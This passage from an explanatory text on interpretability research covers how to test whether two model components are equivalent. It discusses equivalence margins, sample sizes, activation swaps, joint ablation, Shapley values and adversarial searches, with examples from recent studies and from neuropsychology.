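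This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this test to compare two kinds of decoder across ten models, with a margin of 0.03. The results below are for the ablation example with a margin of 0.1. Each test statistic has to exceed about 1.645 to show equivalence.

| Prompts | Standard error | (0.02 + 0.1)/SE | (0.1 − 0.02)/SE | 90% interval | Result |
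|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.11 to 0.15 | Equivalence not established |
| 400 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Equivalent within 0.1 |

Neither experiment shows a significant difference, but only the larger one supports equivalence. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so if the 400 prompts come from a few templates, the real uncertainty may be much larger.

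Two things can be equivalent within a margin and still differ. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners' ratings of two systems differed by 0.115 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval, from 0.002 to 0.229, is within the chosen margin of 0.25 but excludes zero.

The margin can decide the outcome of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing tokens to different parts of a language model. Of ten pairs of designs, five were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. As a control, the paper included another kind of router, whose loss was 0.033 lower than the best of these designs (90% interval for the difference: −0.041 to −0.025). The control fails the test at 0.03, so the test can detect a difference of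 about that size. The control would pass at 0.05, the widest margin in the paper.

In the same paper, two training runs of one design differed by 0.013, and the 95% interval excluded zero. An equivalence margin below 0.013 would be hard to defend when comparing designs, because two runs of the same design could differ by more than that margin.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data weakens the conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates the smallest margin that each result would have passed, but uses it only as a bound on the difference, without declaring equivalence. For one replication, that margin was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

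Published claims often lack a margin altogether. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)s/m)²

When the readout is accuracy, s² is roughly the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Singh applied the formula to two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, for which this share was 17.66% on 1,000 maths problems. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives a sample size of 2,730 items, nearly three times as many as Singh ran.

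Even that many items are too few for the stated aim of an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. The constant 0.842 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both tests must succeed, and the chance of that is about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% chance that both succeed and raises the requirement to about 3,780 items.

### Readouts and individual inputs

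The test that needs the least computation compares several metrics on runs the researcher already has. A single run gives the logit of every token, so accuracy, the logit difference and the change in the whole output distribution take almost no extra computation. Comparing them can reveal differences that one metric hides, as perplexity hid differences between the two paths in Falcon-H1. The test still misses any difference that affects only a later token or an unmeasured task.

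Storing the effect on each input, as well as the average, takes little extra work. Singh's two compressed models had accuracies only 0.58 percentage points apart, but on 9.12% of the problems only the first was right, and on 8.54% only the second was. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models differed on individual items.

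*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier findings that a steering vector with the intended effect on average can have almost no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. An engineer choosing between two places to steer would want to know whether steering fails on the same inputs at both.

Per-input differences between A and B need a baseline because some ablations are random. If a researcher replaces A's output with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, repeating the ablation with another random prompt will give somewhat different results. A difference between A and B is informative only if it exceeds the difference between repeated ablations of A. Even if A and B match on every input, this shows only that they are equivalent under that intervention.

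### Swaps, doses and paths

Swapping in values from other inputs tests whether a component's content matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the lead by 24%.

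But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions barely changed the lead. Their activations hardly varied between questions, typically deviating by 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on the signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular question. With zero-ablation alone, these neurons could look equivalent to a group that carries the answer itself.

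Swaps can also do damage unrelated to the copied content. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (the answer is Scar). Yavuz then set 12 neurons to the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across the models, this made the intermediate answer, here "Simba", more probable than the right one. Swapping random neurons never did this.

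Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead in the median case, so part of the original effect was disruption. To test whether the content of the copied values matters, an experiment needs both a relevant source and an unrelated one, and should measure both the target answer's gain and the original answer's loss.

Source prompts that share most of their words with the original tend to cause less disruption, but Li and Janson point out that replacements from such prompts can preserve information about the original input. Testing whether A and B are interchangeable also requires swaps between the two.

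The next test repeats an edit at several strengths. According to the dose law, later components can respond in proportion to a signal, and testing a single strength may not distinguish that response from an all-or-nothing one. A fair comparison also needs matched edits, which the Mamba experiments lacked.

Changes to components A and B can reasonably be matched by absolute size or by size relative to each component's usual variation. Suppose A's output has a standard deviation of 1 and B's has a standard deviation of 10. Adding 2 to each output moves the residual stream equally far, but is a large change for A and a small one for B. Adding two standard deviations to each is equally unusual for both, but moves the residual stream ten times as far for B. The evidence for equivalence is stronger if A and B respond alike under both kinds of matching. Anyone claiming equivalence from only one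 has to state which.

Testing a range of doses cannot reveal pathways that cancel at every dose, as in the contraceptive pill example. To find them, the researcher has to edit one path at a time or calculate each path's contribution. This requires more runs, and the number of paths grows quickly with the model's depth. Holding the other paths fixed can also put the model in a state that no input produces, so the measured effect of a path may be larger than ordinary inputs can produce.

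### Joint ablation

So far, each test has changed A or B while leaving the other in place. Joint ablation removes both and compares four scores. If M is the score of the intact model, the interaction is

I = M − M(A off) − M(B off) + M(both off)

The interaction between A and B is the sum of the losses from removing each one separately, minus the loss from removing both. If A and B are redundant, the score might be 1 with both present, 1 with either one removed, and 0 with both removed. The interaction is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because removing either one alone causes no loss but removing both causes a loss of 1.

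| How the parts combine | Intact | A off | B off | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have equal ablation scores in all three rows, so ablating each one separately would make them look equally important. The rows differ in their interaction. Some papers, including Yavuz's, reverse the subtraction, so redundancy has a positive sign.

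In *ERGO-ML and how to directly infer the multi-temperature nature of intra-cluster gas*, Braspenning, Pillepich and colleagues (2026) measured two pathways this way. Their network uses a galaxy cluster's X-ray spectrum to estimate how much gas of each temperature lies along a line of sight through the cluster. One pathway is designed for narrow features, such as the spectral lines of particular elements, and the other for broad features, such as the spectrum's overall shape. The network joins their outputs before making its prediction.

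The researchers replaced each pathway's output with its average over the test set, first separately and then together. They divided the size of each separate effect, and the size of the interaction, by the sum of all three. The narrow pathway's share was 0.56, the broad pathway's was 0.34 and the interaction's was 0.10.

These shares use absolute values, so they do not show the interaction's sign. If both separate effects are positive, at 56 and 34 units, an interaction of −10 would mean that removing both pathways changes the prediction by 100 units, which suggests some redundancy. An interaction of +10 would mean a change of 80 units, which suggests that the pathways partly depend on each other. Reporting the four original scores would have shown the sign.

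The interaction also depends on the readout's scale. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the right answer's logit lead over one rival, and nothing else contributes. On the logit scale, the interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. The probability of the right answer is about 0.998 with both components, 0.953 with either alone and 0.5 with neither, so the interaction on the probability scale is about −0.41. The components look redundant on that scale only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

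Different authors also use "redundancy" for different patterns. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites a companion study that removed pairs of features from a model of gene activity. For every pair, the joint effect on later features was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a median ratio of joint effect to sum of 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy because the effects overlap. In the table above, however, the joint effect is smaller than the sum when both parts are needed and larger when one is a spare.

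Joint ablation can expose a backup that single ablation misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect in an intact model. For example, if y = a + (1 − a)b, changing b has no effect when a = 1, but y equals b when a = 0.

One method starts with a set of components the researcher already considers important. It measures how much each other component matters with that set present and with it removed, then ranks the components by the increase. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, removing the three name movers alone does little damage. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

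The method ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, while the best score from the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because earlier researchers identified these backups by measuring heads after removing the name movers.

A researcher who does not know where to start has to test pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and some backups may appear only after three or more removals. A large negative interaction does not prove that two components are equivalent. In the network from the start of this section, y = max(a, min(b, 1)), the four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, but only A can raise the output above 1. The interaction also does not distinguish redundancy from compensation.

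### Shapley values and adversarial subsets

A Shapley value summarises a component's effect across different combinations of the others. Starting with every component off, the researcher switches them on one at a time and records how much the score rises when A comes on. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order. For two components it is

φ_A = ½[M − M(A off)] + ½[M(B off) − M(both off)]

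Two redundant parts each get a Shapley value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, although ablating either one alone doesn't change the score. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with every part ablated.

They are less useful for judging equivalence. In all three rows of the joint ablation table, A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5, so these values do not reveal whether the parts are redundant, independent or both necessary. With only two components, subtracting one value from the other gives

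φ_A − φ_B = M(B off) − M(A off)

which is exactly the difference between their single ablation effects. With more components, the Shapley values can separate two that have equal single effects, because they include combinations in which a backup is missing. But they are still averages, and opposite effects in different combinations can cancel.

Computing exact values requires a score for every subset. This is practical for a group of 12 neurons, which has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured all of them for each group. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so a researcher would have to estimate the values from a random sample of orderings of the heads.

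Yavuz used the full set of scores to test whether one part of a group could replace another. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, it contained at least two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each changed the answer alone. Each subset only had to push the answer past a threshold, so this doesn't show that the subsets are equivalent. Such pairs occurred in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's original lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

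Random subsets may miss a rare combination that reveals a difference between two components, A and B. An adversarial search looks for one directly by choosing which other components to ablate so that the effects of removing A and removing B differ as much as possible. The search can give each component a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and adjust these numbers by following the gradient.

The same approach tests a claim that a small circuit produces all of the output. Suppose the components outside the circuit contribute 3, 2, −3 and −2. Ablating all four leaves the output unchanged, so the circuit appears complete. An adversary that ablates only the two components with positive contributions lowers the output by 5. A researcher who searches for small circuits by ablating everything else can unintentionally select a circuit like this, because the cancellation makes it score well.

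An unrestricted adversarial search can appear to refute a sound claim by exploiting accidental details of a single input. Using the same set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs limits this. The search can also remove combinations of parts that would never be missing together in use. It may also miss the worst case, so failing to find a difference is evidence of equivalence only to the extent that the same search can find differences planted as a test.

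The table brings the tests together.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference, but an interval wider than the margin | None | Whether the components differ |
| Interval inside a margin chosen beforehand | Equal average effects within that margin | Differences on individual inputs |
| Equal removal effects, but only one responds to swaps | The components differ in how their content depends on the input | Response to edits that add a fixed vector |
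| Equal removal effects, but unequal effects of stronger edits | The components differ as places to steer | Which one the model normally relies on |
| Little net effect, but strong effects on separate paths | Opposing pathways | Whether training produced the balance |
| No effect alone, but a large effect together | Redundancy or self-repair | Whether the backup signal was already present |
| A matters more for one task and B for another | The components are not equivalent over the two tasks | What each one computes |
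| Agreement on all tests, including swaps between A and B | Equivalence over the tested sets | Other inputs, edits and readouts |

### Whether a hidden difference matters

A difference between components that doesn't affect the model's output doesn't matter to someone who only needs to predict that output on inputs already tested. For that purpose, two descriptions of the model's internals are equally good if they give the same predictions.

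Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how many such descriptions there can be. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, many subnetworks reproduced the full network's output perfectly, and each could have several valid interpretations. They also tested two different algorithms as explanations, and both passed interchange tests perfectly, each in several places in the network.

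In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable under the field's usual criteria. They discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or manipulate the network. This standard supports ignoring hidden differences when the aim is prediction. When the aim is manipulation, the interventions used to test equivalence should include the planned edits, because an explanation that fails under those edits does not meet the standard.

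Language models also provide evidence that different structures can perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of word also helped with other kinds. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance, and the computation still worked when the researchers swapped internal values between word types.

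When the researchers tested a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its selected components, its accuracy was up to 0.85 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they kept only the selected connections. The looser test made incomplete circuits look complete.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite result for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the analyst's choices, including the discovery method, the ablation and the metric, and obtained 7,561 usable results. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

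The choices also changed what an analyst would report. The most common conclusion (41%) was that the behaviour is in early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers. Some of this variation came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. With size held fixed and left out of the report, the reported location still differed in 27% of pairs.

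These studies do not directly contradict each other, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words while using one discovery method on a simple task, whereas Mahale varied the method on a harder task. Structural differences can be harmless in one case and come with different behaviour in another, and only a functional test can distinguish the two cases. Both studies compared whole circuits in small models, so neither shows how often two single components that differ in structure also behave differently.

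Hidden differences matter most when someone plans to change the model. A pruning method that scores each head alone could delete both GPT-2's name movers and their backups, because removing either set may seem to do little damage. Someone editing the network y = max(a, min(b, 1)) could choose component B and find that no edit to it raises the output above 1. Monitoring a constant component would reveal nothing about the input, even if removing that component did as much damage as removing an informative one.

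New inputs can expose a difference without any edit. Singh's compressed models had nearly equal accuracy on the maths problems but failed on different ones. If a new set contained mostly problems that only one model could solve, that model would score higher. The prediction argument therefore holds only while the inputs stay close to the tested ones, and a user may not know how they will change.

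Neuropsychologists look for tasks that reveal such differences. In a double dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability more than another, and damage elsewhere has the reverse effect. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of numbers but could form almost no lasting memories of new events. The patient K.F., with damage to a different area, could repeat only one or two numbers reliably but had normal long-term learning.

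A single dissociation may simply mean that one task is harder, so any damage affects it more. A double dissociation makes that explanation much less likely, because the order of difficulty would have to reverse. Qwen3.5 shows a similar crossover, where removing attention did more harm on retrieval questions and removing the recurrent layers did more harm on books. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of layer are not equivalent over both kinds of text. It does not show that either kind is a self-contained module for one task, because partly specialised components in a single network can produce the same pattern.

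Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated a classic microprocessor running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the games from starting. Transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game, and one game can fail because it happens to use an operation that the others do not. It would therefore be misleading to call such a part a "Donkey Kong transistor".

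The microprocessor also shows why equal lesion effects are weak evidence of equal function. Any two transistors whose removal stops all three games get the same score, even if one belongs to the clock and the other helps to add numbers. An engineer can tell them apart from the circuit diagram, but a researcher studying a trained network has all the connections and weights without a designer's account of what each part is for. The researcher has to look for an input or an edit that reveals a difference between the two components.
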